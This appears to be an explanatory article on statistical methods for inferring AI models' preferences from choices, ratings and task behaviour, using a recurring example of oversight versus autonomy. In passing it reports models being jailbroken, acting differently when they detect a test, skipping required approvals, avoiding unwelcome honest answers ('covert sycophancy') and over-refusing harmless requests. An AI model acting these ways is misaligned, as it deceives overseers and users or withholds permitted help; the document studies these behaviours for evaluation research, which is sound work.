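# Inferring AI models' latent preferences from choices, ratings and behaviour

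## What a latent preference is and what data bear on it

A latent preference of an AI model is an unobserved quantity that explains which options the model chooses or favours. Most research on latent preferences concerns large language models, the text-producing systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. To infer a preference, researchers ask a model to choose between outcomes or rate them, or they watch what it does in a task. They then fit a statistical model to the responses, usually one that psychologists or economists first built for human subjects.

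A model's choices, ratings and behaviour can suggest different preferences, which makes its latent preference hard to infer. In a hypothetical case, a researcher asks a model ten times whether it would rather work under human oversight or with full autonomy, and accepts only "A" or "B" as an answer. The model chooses oversight nine times. When the researcher asks it to rate each arrangement from 1 to 7, it gives both a 6. The researcher then has the model clean up a file store, where it can ask a person for approval before deleting anything, and it asks in 11 of 20 runs.

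These three results may all reflect one mild lean towards oversight, which each procedure distorts differently. The forced choice doesn't allow the answer "about the same", the whole-number rating can hide a small gap, and the file task requires the extra effort of asking. Or the results may reflect no common quantity, and the model may have one habit for abstract questions about AI oversight and unrelated habits for rating scales and for files. Three results on one pair of options cannot show which explanation is right. The researcher would need to test many outcomes and check whether those that win forced choices by a wide margin also get higher ratings and more protection in tasks.

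Ties like the one in the ratings also occur in real data. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 language models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing abstract values, and between 48.2% and 100% of each model's answers were neutral. A forced choice would have turned all of those into wins and losses. People show a related mismatch between choices and valuations. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) starts from the "preference reversals" that Lichtenstein and Slovic found in 1971, in which more people choose the safer of two options than put a higher value on it. Choices and valuations may carry different noise, so a mismatch between them does not by itself prove that there is no underlying preference.

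### Preference, propensity and capability

A capability is what a system can do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a latent property, more of which is always better for success. A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, and either too much or too little of it can do harm. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations*, a working document from early 2024, illustrates the difference with an example from the evaluation group Apollo Research. GPT-3.5 had a propensity to refuse requests for harmful content, but it was capable of producing such content and did so once a user had "jailbroken" it, that is, worked around its training with a special prompt. The document stresses that a propensity concerns which behaviour a model prioritises when it acts, and leaves the model's motives open.

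A preference adds a comparison to a propensity. A model that writes long answers has a propensity to write them, but it shows a preference for them only if it could have given a short answer and chose not to. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, accordingly define preferences as stable dispositions to choose certain kinds of tasks. Capability can be mistaken for a propensity or a preference. If the model in the file store skips approval because it never found the approval tool, the figure of 11 out of 20 measures its skill with tools. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues guard against this by writing items (single questions or tasks) so easy that ability should not decide the outcome.

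### The "as if" reading

Once researchers have enough of a model's choices, they can fit a utility to each outcome, a number that is higher the more often the model chooses that outcome. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, write that a model's behaviour can be explained "as if" it came from preference orderings, but they don't claim to describe the mechanism. On this reading, a utility summarises past choices and predicts new ones, but it isn't evidence that the model has a mechanism that computes it or an experience that goes with it.

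In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500. They found that larger models' choices fitted a utility function better and contained fewer cycles, and concluded that value systems emerge in language models "in a meaningful sense". The coherence is a real finding, but a stored list of answers could also be perfectly coherent. Evidence about mechanism has to come from inside the network, which Mazeika and colleagues also examine.

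When a model must answer with a single token (a unit of text such as "A"), it turns an internal score for each possible token, called a logit, into a probability. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that this rule is exactly the conditional logit model that economists use for consumer choice, so one can treat the logits as utilities. But this equivalence holds for any network of this type, including one whose logits depend only on which option came first. Before interpreting logits as utilities of outcomes, researchers need to test whether they depend on the content of the options and not on the labels or the order.

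Philosophers of economics have the same disagreement about human preferences. Dietrich and List defend "mentalism", the view that preferences are as real as electrons, though unobservable. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, argues for the behavioural interpretation even where the aim is to explain choices in everyday psychological terms. Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, sides with the mentalists for descriptive work. These studies describe models, so his position is a serious challenge to the "as if" reading. That reading is still the safer place to start, because the choice data contain only behaviour. Mentalism also provides a usable test, since a real state behind the choices ought to show up in more than one kind of data.

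### Kinds of data

An instrument is a procedure for eliciting and scoring responses. The main kinds of data differ in what ends up in the researcher's file.

| Kind of data | What the researcher records | In the oversight case |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | Which of two options the model named | Oversight, 9 times in 10 |
| Rating | A number on a fixed scale | 6 and 6 |
| Behavioural item | Pass or fail (1 or 0) | Asked before deleting: 11 passes in 20 |
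| Costly choice | What the model gave up, or the price at which it switched | Extra steps accepted in order to keep a human reviewer |
| Judged free text | A label or score that a judge gave the response | "States its assumptions" |
| Refusal | That no usable answer came, and of what type | "I have no preference" |

Economists distinguish stated preferences (what someone says they prefer) from revealed preferences (what their choices in a concrete task imply), but researchers disagree about where to draw the line for language models. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares models' answers to general prompts with their decisions in detailed scenarios, and counts the decisions as revealed preferences. Wang and colleagues object that a model steering an imaginary trolley still faces no actual choice. In their own experiments, the model picks one of two tasks and must then do it. This is a stricter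 test, but it assumes that having to do the task gives the model a stake in the choice, which a sceptic could deny.

A person, a program or another language model has to score free-text responses. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label records of agents doing everyday tasks on 23 dimensions of behaviour, such as when, if ever, the agent asks the user questions (before its first answer, afterwards, both or never). They also asked the agents' models how they typically behave. The self-reports matched the most common observed behaviour on only about half of the 23 dimensions.

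Refusals also belong in the data. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) asked eight models about 15 outcomes using five instruments, and classified every response before scoring it. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18.4% of the scorable questions, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused none. Questions asking for a rate of exchange between two outcomes got usable answers 71.9% of the time, compared with 92.3% for questions that graded intensity in words. Dropping refusals therefore removes more data from some models and question formats than from others, so the remaining answers are not a random sample.

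### Orderings within a model, positions between models

The word "preference" covers two different questions. One is how a single model orders many outcomes. Chawla and colleagues ask it when they show a model every pair from a set of 50 items, which makes 1,225 pairs, each in two orders and four wordings. In miniature, and with invented counts, the data for one model look like this:

| Option 1 | Option 2 | Chose option 1 | Chose option 2 |
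|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Autonomy | 9 | 1 |
| Human oversight | Free time | 6 | 4 |
| Free time | Autonomy | 7 | 3 |

The other question is where many models stand on one trait. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, ask it with up to 192 models and 5,255 test items. They write $x_{mj}$ for the scored response of model $m$ to item $j$, where 1 is the response that the benchmark rewards. Their data have a row for each model:

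| | Asks before deleting | Reports its own error | Stops when told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model Q | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Model R | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Neither table can replace the other. If oversight has a utility of 1.2 in one model and 0.6 in another, the first model does not necessarily favour oversight more, because each utility is relative to the other outcomes in that model's table and to the noise in that model's choices. Model P's place at the top of the second table does not show what P would give up to keep human oversight.

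The two questions also reveal different facts. Every model passes the last item, so that column cannot help rank the models, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues delete such items before fitting. A study of differences between models cannot detect a tendency that they all share, but that tendency can be the clearest result in a study of orderings. For example, all 20 models that Wang and colleagues tested ranked requests for product recommendations and ethical judgments low among the questions they could answer.

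### The logistic function and likelihood

Both questions lead to the same curve. The logistic function turns any number into a probability:

$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The logistic function gives 0.50 at $x = 0$, 0.73 at 1, 0.88 at 2, and 0.27 at −1. When studying a single model, $x$ is the gap between the utilities of two outcomes. If oversight has utility 1.5 and autonomy 0.5, the model should choose oversight 73% of the time. When comparing many models, the simplest version defines $x$ as the gap between a model's trait level and an item's difficulty, which is the trait level at which a model passes half the time. A model with a trait level of 1.5 should pass an item of difficulty 0.5 in 73% of attempts. Richer versions multiply the gap by the item's discrimination, which sets how sharply the probability of passing changes with the trait level.

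The formula uses only the differences between utilities, so adding 10 to every utility changes no prediction. The zero is therefore arbitrary, and "twice as much utility" has no meaning. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, compares scales of this kind to degrees Celsius, where differences are meaningful but ratios are not.

Likelihood is the probability of the observed data under a given value of the unknown quantity. The researcher tries out values and keeps the one that makes the data most probable. For nine choices of oversight and one of autonomy, a utility gap $d$ has the likelihood $\sigma(d)^9 \times (1 - \sigma(d))$:

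| Utility gap $d$ | Predicted share choosing oversight | Likelihood of 9 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.016 |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.031 |

The best-fitting gap is about 2.2. Indifference makes the ten choices about 40 times less probable than that gap does, so it looks unlikely, but a gap of 3 fits almost as well as 2.2. The choices therefore establish the direction of this preference, but its size remains rather uncertain.

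The multiplication assumes that the responses are independent once the utilities are known. Items that share a passage or a prompt template can break this assumption, according to the Stanford chapter. A hundred repeats of one prompt give a precise estimate of how the model answers that prompt, but much less information about how it answers a reworded version.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated. Validity is whether it measures what its user takes it to measure. If a model always names the first option, it will choose oversight 10 times in 10 when oversight is listed first, and repeating the test will give the same result. The measurement is perfectly reliable, but it isn't a valid measure of a preference for oversight, because the model would choose oversight 0 times in 10 if the order were swapped.

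*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that 28 sets of fitted utilities, from seven models and four subject areas, predicted unseen choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944. Those choices had the same format as the ones used for fitting, so the figure is good evidence that the models' forced-choice answers are consistent with one another, but poor evidence about what the models do elsewhere. In *AgentHabit*, agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect, was 0.851 when a judge model labelled the same records again and 0.718 between different judges. Both figures measure reliability. To check validity, Song and colleagues compared the judge they finally used with human annotators, and it gave the majority's label in 83.5% of cases.

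### What the estimates are for

People use these estimates to compare models, and benchmark scores already feed into leaderboards and release decisions. The usual error is to mistake which trait a score measures. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models that did well at refusing harmful requests on HarmBench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful (the correlation was around −0.7). A buyer who treats the HarmBench score as a measure of general safety may end up with a model that refuses harmless requests.

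*Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* anticipates that, in safety evaluation, a developer might have to show that a model's propensity for some dangerous act is below a threshold. An estimate that is too low can then lead to the release of a dangerous system, and small samples can easily produce one. For example, an agent that skips a required approval in 3% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 100 test runs without skipping any ($0.97^{100} \approx 0.048$). A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, and repeating the same test doesn't correct for that.

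Errors matter most for welfare claims, because some decisions already rely on them. Hung reports that Anthropic committed in November 2025 to keep the weights of retired models, question each model before retirement and publish the answers. Its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can already end distressing conversations. A developer could waste effort on a wish that the question's wording produced, or overlook an interest that matters, if models have interests at all. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses philosophical views on which having a desire is just being disposed to act in the right ways. Even on those views, the relevant evidence is the whole pattern of behaviour, and a set of A-or-B answers covers only a small part of it.

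Hung found no stable difference between models on four outcomes, including weight deletion and exit from distressing conversations, and concludes that the study cannot measure those welfare claims. That is right for claims that one model cares more than another. But a preference that every model held equally would also show no difference between them, so the result is not evidence that models are indifferent to having their weights deleted.

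## Collecting choices, ratings and behaviour

Statistical analysis cannot correct some faults in the data. For example, if the options always appear in the same order, an AI model's habit of naming the first one can look like a preference. A collection protocol therefore has to vary anything that might affect an answer, other than the outcomes being compared, and record each variation.

### A protocol for pairwise choices

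The protocol of Chawla and colleagues is a good template. It starts with a fixed list of 50 items for each of four tasks. Models must say which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life. The last two tasks have correct answers, so the researchers could compare a model's ordering with the correct one.

A study of preferences can check whether a model's answers depend on the content of the options. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* includes outcomes that differ only in how many people of one country or religion, or animals of one species, the model would save. In all 21 sets of fitted utilities with such outcomes, the average rank correlation between utility and number saved was above 0.99 (1 means an identical order), so the answers did depend on content. Passing this minimum test doesn't validate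 the model's ranking of one religion against another.

The next step is to write several wordings of the prompt. Chawla and colleagues wrote four per task, using two phrasings of the question, each with and without a role such as "professional comedian" for the jokes. Varying the role is riskier than rephrasing the question. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had models rate cover letters as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach, and the ratings shifted with the role even though it should not affect a letter's quality. Researchers should therefore report results for each wording as well as the pooled result.

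Chawla and colleagues then show each pair in both orders and label the options with two random letters. Their algorithm, as written, draws the letters once per pair and keeps each letter with the same item in all eight combinations of wording and order. If the letters were A and Q, a model that prefers A to Q would favour the same item every time that pair came up. The effect should roughly cancel over an item's 49 pairings, but within a single pair it looks like a preference for the item. That matters in a study of inconsistent choices, and drawing new letters for each query would avoid it without adding any queries.

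With 1,225 pairs, four wordings, two orders and $M$ repeats, the number of queries is

$$1{,}225 \times 4 \times 2 \times M = 9{,}800M$$

Ten repeats would take 98,000 queries for one model on one task and give 80 answers per pair. Repeats add information only if the model's output can vary. At temperature 0, a setting that always selects the most likely token, the model normally repeats its answer, so the researcher learns which option wins but not how often it would win.

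For larger sets of outcomes, studies test only a sample of the pairs, and the sample limits which outcomes they can compare. Wang and colleagues had 200 questions in ten categories, or 19,900 possible pairs. They numbered the questions in each category from 1 to 20 and compared only questions with the same number, which left 900 pairs. This is enough to rank the categories, but no chain of comparisons links a question numbered 7 to one numbered 8, so the choices alone cannot place those two on a common scale.

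Finally, the researcher stores one row per query, with the model version, wording, order, labels, raw text and parsed answer. Refusals and malformed answers each need their own code. Chawla and colleagues discard answers that they cannot parse, so the number of answers varies from pair to pair. Another researcher can reverse that decision if the raw rows are kept.

### Position bias and indifference

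Suppose a model's answer depends on the utility gap $d$ between oversight and autonomy and on a bias $b$ towards whichever option comes first. It then chooses oversight with probability $\sigma(d+b)$ when oversight is first and $\sigma(d-b)$ when it is second.

| Utility gap $d$ | Bias $b$ | Chooses oversight when first | Chooses oversight when second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
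| 0 | 3 | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 1 | 3 | 98% | 12% | 55% |

Averaging makes the models in the first two rows look the same, although one has a huge position bias and the other has none. It stops the bias from favouring either outcome but hides its size. It also makes real preferences look weaker. In the last row, a preference that would show up as 73% without the bias shrinks to 55%.

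The separate figures for each order allow a better correction. Taking the logarithm of the odds undoes the logistic function. In the last row, this gives 4 for one order and −2 for the other. Their mean, 1, is the true utility gap, and half their difference, 3, is the bias. Wang and colleagues do something similar for all pairs at once by fitting a separate term for position.

Wang and colleagues found biases larger than 3 in three of the 20 models when the models chose between professional tasks. They report bias in Elo points, the scale used for chess ratings, on which 400 points multiply the odds by ten, so a bias of 3 is about 520 points. Llama 3.3 70B had a bias of 964 points towards the first option, so the odds of it choosing the first of two equally attractive tasks were 257 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of 639 points towards the second. Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards the second option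 with questions and the first with professional tasks, so researchers cannot measure a model's bias on one kind of item and use that to correct for its bias on another. Models that could reason before answering had smaller biases on average.

Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always A" as a model's way of expressing indifference. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. At $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it chose the car. A constant bias towards the first option would produce the same pattern if it were strong enough to decide the $3,000 choice but too weak to change the other two. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports that position bias mostly affects choices between options close in utility, which fits both explanations. Averaging over orders also improved predictions of unseen choices for many models, which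 is a good reason to average but doesn't prove that "A" is a learned signal of indifference. And when the bias is as strong as Llama's, a model can answer "A" in both orders despite having a clear preference.

With more than two options, researchers can use a Latin square, a rotation that puts every option in every position equally often. *CCD-Bench* (2025) does this with dilemmas that have ten answers, each representing a cultural region. It describes the association between position and choice, pooled over 17 models, as negligible. But when models chose the Eastern European answer, it was listed first 15.5% of the time, compared with the 10% expected without bias. Pooling models can also hide opposite biases, like those of Llama and Sonnet 4.5.

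Position bias can also look like incoherence. Wang and colleagues found fewer cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A) in more capable models. When they excluded models with a position bias of 200 points or more, the correlation between capability and cycles on professional tasks was only −0.25 and not statistically significant. They still prefer the results for all models, because a model whose choices depend on layout is incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for describing behaviour, but the filtered result is more relevant to inferring latent preferences, since cycles caused by layout are not evidence of how a model orders the outcomes.

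### Forcing an answer or allowing neutrality

When a prompt offers no neutral answer, a model can express indifference by always choosing option A. Khan and colleagues tested the effect of offering a neutral answer by asking GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in 11 countries. Mazeika and colleagues had found that it valued these lives unequally. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose the midpoint for every pair of countries. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, it ranked some countries above others. Khan and colleagues conclude that such preferences are largely products of the question format.

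This conclusion is too strong. Developers may have trained the model to give the neutral answer to questions about the worth of human lives, in which case the answer reflects a policy on what to say. A model with no preference should also score the countries about equally when forced to choose, and GPT-4o did not. But the margins are more informative than the ranking, which may exaggerate a tiny preference. A model that favours one country in 52% of answers produces the same ranking as one that favours it in 95%.

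Mahajan and colleagues tested how neutral answers affect the agreement between stated and revealed preferences. For stated preferences, models compared 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, in questions worded five ways. For revealed preferences, models chose between two actions in 3,000 detailed dilemmas, and each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action. The researchers compared three setups, which allowed the neutral answers "equal" and "depends" in neither part, only in the stated part, or in both. They removed all neutral answers before ranking the values.

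| Neutral answers allowed | Rank correlation between stated and revealed values | Correlation of that agreement with capability (16 models) |
|---|---|---|
| In neither part | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B | −0.20 (p = 0.47) |
| In the stated part | Higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B | 0.58 (p = 0.02) |
| In both parts | Near zero or negative for many models | −0.04 (p = 0.88) |

Allowing neutrality in the stated part probably helps because it removes pairs on which the model has little or no preference. Allowing it in both parts also removes much of the behavioural data. Some small Mistral models gave neutral answers to nearly every dilemma, and a model that is neutral in 95% of them leaves only 150 choices for ranking 16 values. There is often too little data left to tell whether models act against their stated values, so the low correlations in the last row don't show that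 they do.

The three protocols would lead to three different conclusions about the same models. A careful study would ask each question both ways and publish the neutrality rates. It would also treat "equal" and "depends" as separate answers, because a model may have firm preferences that vary with the situation. For such a model, "depends" is the accurate answer to an abstract question about privacy and truthfulness.

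Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by putting each model's stated ranking of values into its instructions before the dilemmas. Agreement between the ranking and the model's choices often fell, and it fell consistently for Claude models.

### Choices that the model must carry out

Those dilemmas are hypothetical, whereas Wang and colleagues had each model do the task it chose. In each trial, the model names its choice on the first line and starts the work below it. In the first of three experiments, the model chooses between a short version of a task and one twice as long. Some tasks are tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others are creative, such as writing metaphors. The researchers compare the two kinds at equal output length to separate an aversion to tedium from a general preference for short answers.

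The second experiment offers pairs of questions from ten categories. Nine contain real questions from the website Quora. The tenth contains "leisure" questions. To make these, the researchers let models write about any topic they chose, then had a language model invent questions that would prompt such texts. The third experiment uses professional tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark.

Models chose the short version more often when the task was tedious. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, this tendency grew with capability (a correlation of 0.83), but the trend was weaker and not statistically significant among the nine that never do. Nearly every model ranked leisure questions highest. Among professional tasks, scientific and technical work ranked highest and real estate lowest. Models also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not welcome, which Wang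 and colleagues call "covert sycophancy". The effect was about 310 Elo points, or odds of roughly 6 to 1 against choosing such a question over one whose other labelled features are the same.

The design guarantees that the choice determines what the model does next. Even if having to do the work gives the model a stake in the choice, the choice may come from the same process as a stated preference. The model still answers with a letter before doing any work, and the GDPval prompt asks which task it would "prefer". None of the experiments offers the same pairs without the work, so they can't show whether having to do the work changes the choice. In the GDPval experiment, the researchers also cut off the output after 300 tokens, so the models had to do only the beginning of the task. The models did not know about the cutoff, so it could not have influenced their choices.

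The labels cause a separate problem. A language model wrote the leisure questions and people wrote the rest, so the two groups differ in more than topic. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a feature correlated with their labels could be driving the choices. For the result on unwelcome answers, they used each model's own labels, and the 20 models agreed only moderately on which questions qualified (0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The result is therefore stronger evidence that models avoid the questions they label this way than that they all avoid the same questions.

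### The effect of scale and response length

A model's ratings depend partly on the number of points on the scale. When Khan and colleagues changed a rating scale from four points to five or six, the models' apparent cultural preferences shifted, and the six-point scale tended to produce more dispersed or extreme ratings. A study that compares models therefore has to use the same scale for all of them, and a study that makes claims about a single model should try several scales.

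Response length also affects which values a model appears to prefer. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) tested five families of small models on 1,360 everyday dilemmas. In the short format, the model picked one of two actions, and the researchers counted this as a preference for the values behind that action. In the long format, it wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those that reflected its most preferred values, and values that appeared earlier scored higher. The scores from short and long answers correlated only weakly.

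Those formats differ in scoring as well as length, since one score comes from decisions and the other from the order of arguments. Some scores were also too unstable to correlate strongly with anything. OLMo 7B, for example, ordered values differently each time it answered the same dilemmas. The comparison among long answers is cleaner because only the number of arguments changes. Scores from 5 arguments agreed less with those from 10 or 20 than the scores from 10 and 20 agreed with each other. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the effect may differ in today's much larger models. Still, researchers who want to know which values users will see in long answers should collect answers of that kind.

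### Refusals and missing answers

Dropping refusals causes bias when they cluster on certain models and kinds of question, as in Hung's study, but does little harm if they occur at random. Suppose two models would each favour oversight on 45 of 50 mild questions and 25 of 50 charged ones. Model A answers everything and scores 70%. Model B refuses 40 of the charged questions and splits the other ten evenly. Its refusals alone raise its score to 83%, because it favours oversight in 50 of the 60 questions it answers.

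*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* counts an unusable answer as half a vote for each option. Here that rule gives Model B 50 + 20 = 70 votes out of 100, which is correct only because the missing answers would have split evenly. In general, the rule makes missing answers look like indifference. If a pair has nine answers for oversight, one for autonomy and ten refusals, the rule lowers oversight's share from 90% to 70%.

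One remedy is to treat refusal as a response and estimate its probability for each model and question alongside the choice. The simplest version compares the models separately on mild and charged questions. Model B then favours oversight in 5 of its 10 charged answers, the same rate as Model A. The adjustment works if, for a given type of question, refusing is unrelated to the answer the model would have given. If Model B refuses mainly when it leans towards autonomy, we cannot detect this from its remaining answers.

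Researchers who study models' behaviour should record why each run ended, as well as the number of actions. When Wang and colleagues gave models free time with a set of software tools, some weaker models became confused by the tools and quit early. From action counts alone, this would look like a preference for doing little.

Bounds avoid assumptions about the missing answers. Model B's score would be 50% if all 40 of its refusals had been choices of autonomy, and 90% if all had been choices of oversight. Model A's 70% lies inside that range, so the data cannot show which model favours oversight more. If the range is too wide to be useful, the researcher can limit the claim to the questions that the model answers. "When Model B answers, it favours oversight 83% of the time" is true and could help someone who will see only those answers, but it doesn't support the claim that Model B favours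 oversight more than Model A.

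## Estimating one model's utilities from pairwise choices

After collecting the choices, the researcher has win counts for each pair of outcomes, such as 80 for A and 20 for B. A utility model turns these counts into one number per outcome. Most studies of AI models use either Thurstone's model, introduced in 1927, or Bradley and Terry's, introduced in 1952. Both assume that each outcome has a score and that random noise shifts the score in every comparison.

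### From noisy scores to choice probabilities

Let outcome A have utility $u_A$ and noise $e_A$, which takes a new random value each time. The AI model chooses A over B if

$$u_A + e_A > u_B + e_B, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad e_B - e_A < u_A - u_B$$

The probability of choosing A is therefore the probability that the difference in noise is smaller than the gap in utility. If that difference follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavy tails, the result is the Bradley-Terry model:

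$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(u_A - u_B) = \frac{e^{u_A}}{e^{u_A} + e^{u_B}}$$

If each option's noise follows a normal distribution instead, the result is Thurstone's model. Here $\mu$ is an option's mean utility, $s$ is the standard deviation of its noise, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution:

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

When all options are equally noisy, the two models make nearly the same predictions. Thurstone's model can give each option its own noise level, which helps if an AI model answers consistently about $500,000 but erratically about a vaguely worded policy.

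To fit either model, the researcher looks for the utilities that make the observed choices most probable. If outcome $i$ won $w_{ij}$ of its $n_{ij}$ comparisons with outcome $j$, and the model predicts a win with probability $p_{ij}$, the likelihood is

$$L = \prod_{i<j} p_{ij}^{\,w_{ij}} (1 - p_{ij})^{\,n_{ij} - w_{ij}}$$

Both formulas contain only differences between utilities, so researchers have to choose a zero point, usually by setting the average utility to 0. Thurstone's model doesn't fix the unit either, because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves its predictions unchanged. In the Bradley-Terry model, the noise sets the unit, so a utility gap of 1 always means odds of 2.7 to 1.

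Language models often give unanimous answers. If an outcome wins every comparison, raising its utility always improves the fit, so the likelihood has no maximum. Researchers can solve this by penalising extreme values, but the estimated utilities of the best and worst outcomes then depend partly on the size of the penalty.

### A worked example

Suppose A beats B in 80 of 100 choices and B beats C in 70 of 100. In the Bradley-Terry model, the utility gaps are the logarithms of the odds, ln(80/20) = 1.39 and ln(70/30) = 0.85. The gap between A and C is their sum, about 2.2, so the model predicts that A beats C about 90% of the time. Thurstone's model with equal noise predicts 91%.

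Now suppose that A actually beats C in only 60 of 100 choices, which corresponds to a gap of 0.41. The shortfall is about 4.7 standard errors if all 300 choices are independent, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all three pairs gives A a utility of 0.99, B 0.28 and C 0, and the fit is poor everywhere:

| Pair | Observed | Predicted after fitting all three pairs |
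|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 67% |
| B over C | 70% | 57% |
| A over C | 60% | 73% |

With the first two percentages fixed, Thurstone's model, which gives each option its own noise, can lower the prediction for A over C towards 70%, but no further. A single score per option, with independent noise of either kind, therefore cannot explain these choices.

The majority choices are still consistent, since A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. The fitted utilities predict every winner correctly, so an accuracy measure that counts only winners would score this bad fit at 100%. Researchers should therefore also compare the predicted percentages with the observed ones. A later section discusses whether several orderings could explain such data.

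### The procedure of "Utility Engineering"

Mazeika and colleagues used 500 outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. They fitted Thurstone's model with a mean and a variance for each outcome, or 1,000 parameters per AI model. The outcomes form 124,750 pairs, but they asked about only 8,965 of them, collecting ten answers for each order of the two options. That makes roughly 179,000 queries per model, instead of the 2.5 million needed to cover every pair.

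They selected the pairs adaptively:

1. Pair the outcomes at random so that each appears in two pairs, collect the answers and fit the utilities.
2. Among the pairs not yet asked, find those whose fitted means are close (the lowest 10% of gaps) and whose outcomes have had few comparisons (the lowest 20%).
3. Draw up to 500 of these pairs at random, loosening the limits or adding other random pairs if there are too few.
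4. Collect the new answers, refit the utilities and repeat until the budget runs out.

Close pairs are worth asking about because their results are hard to predict. In the Bradley-Terry model, the information that one choice gives about a utility gap is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of a win. This is 0.25 for an even pair and about 0.05 for a pair that splits 95 to 5, so a choice between the even pair gives about five times as much information. Mazeika and colleagues report that adaptive selection gave more accurate utilities than random selection for the same number of queries. Adaptive selection also directs queries to the pairs that position bias affects most, so it is risky unless the researcher asks every question in both orders.

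The test used randomly selected pairs that were left out of the fitting. A prediction counts as correct if the AI model chose the outcome with the higher mean utility more often than the other.

### Coherence and scale

In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues found that fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's held-out choices, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. Across models, accuracy on held-out choices correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

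The trend is real, but its cause is less clear. A weak model may have trouble with any question that requires a letter as the answer, which would lower both its MMLU score and its apparent coherence. Wang and colleagues found that the link between capability and cycles weakened once they excluded models with a strong position bias, which suggests that part of the trend comes from how well models handle the format.

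Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are simple formulas, to predict each outcome's utility from the internal activity of open models. The probes performed near chance in the smallest model and almost as well as the fitted utilities in large ones. Large models therefore represent information about how they will rank an outcome. To show that this information drives their choices, researchers would have to alter it and see whether the choices change.

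Later studies have found similarly high accuracy in newer models. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, all 28 sets of utilities predicted at least 88.9% of held-out choices. Qwen3.5 9B, by far the smallest of the seven models, averaged 93.6%, slightly more than the much larger DeepSeek V3.2 at 93.4%. Seven models are too few to test for a trend, but evidently a model no longer has to be large to reach this accuracy on such questions.

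Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, applied the method to GPT-5.1 and 144 teaching scenarios. With ten answers for each of the 10,296 pairs, the fitted utilities matched 92.8% of the majority choices, and 99.8% of sampled triples contained no cycle. Autenrieth's list of analysis steps doesn't mention holding out any pairs, so the 92.8% probably measures how well the utilities reproduce the choices they were fitted to, which is easier than predicting new ones.

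Other results are evidence against a single utility function that holds in every format. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked language models for amounts of money, such as how much a person would pay for an item. If the answers are $30 for one item and $20 for another, the person should accept $10 to swap the first for the second. The models' answers were not consistent in this way, and Ford and colleagues conclude that no single utility function can summarise them faithfully. The questions were about another person's preferences, so the findings do not contradict the results on the models' own choices. But they do show that ranking options consistently is a weaker requirement than valuing them on a consistent scale.

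### Easy pairs and high accuracy

Fitted utilities can reach 92% accuracy with only a very crude ranking of outcomes. Suppose a model sorts outcomes into six equal tiers and always prefers a higher tier, and the fitted utilities capture the order of the tiers but not the order within them. About one random pair in six falls within a tier, and guessing gets half of those right, so the accuracy is $1 - \tfrac{1}{12}$, or about 92%.

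Autenrieth's scenarios show how the choice of outcomes can create such tiers. Each of 48 teaching principles has one scenario that embodies it, one that is neutral and one that contradicts it, so two-thirds of all pairs compare scenarios of different types. If GPT-5.1 always preferred scenarios that embody a principle to neutral ones, and neutral ones to those that contradict a principle, a rule based only on type would match about 84% of its choices. The 92.8% is about nine percentage points above that, a much smaller margin than the one over chance.

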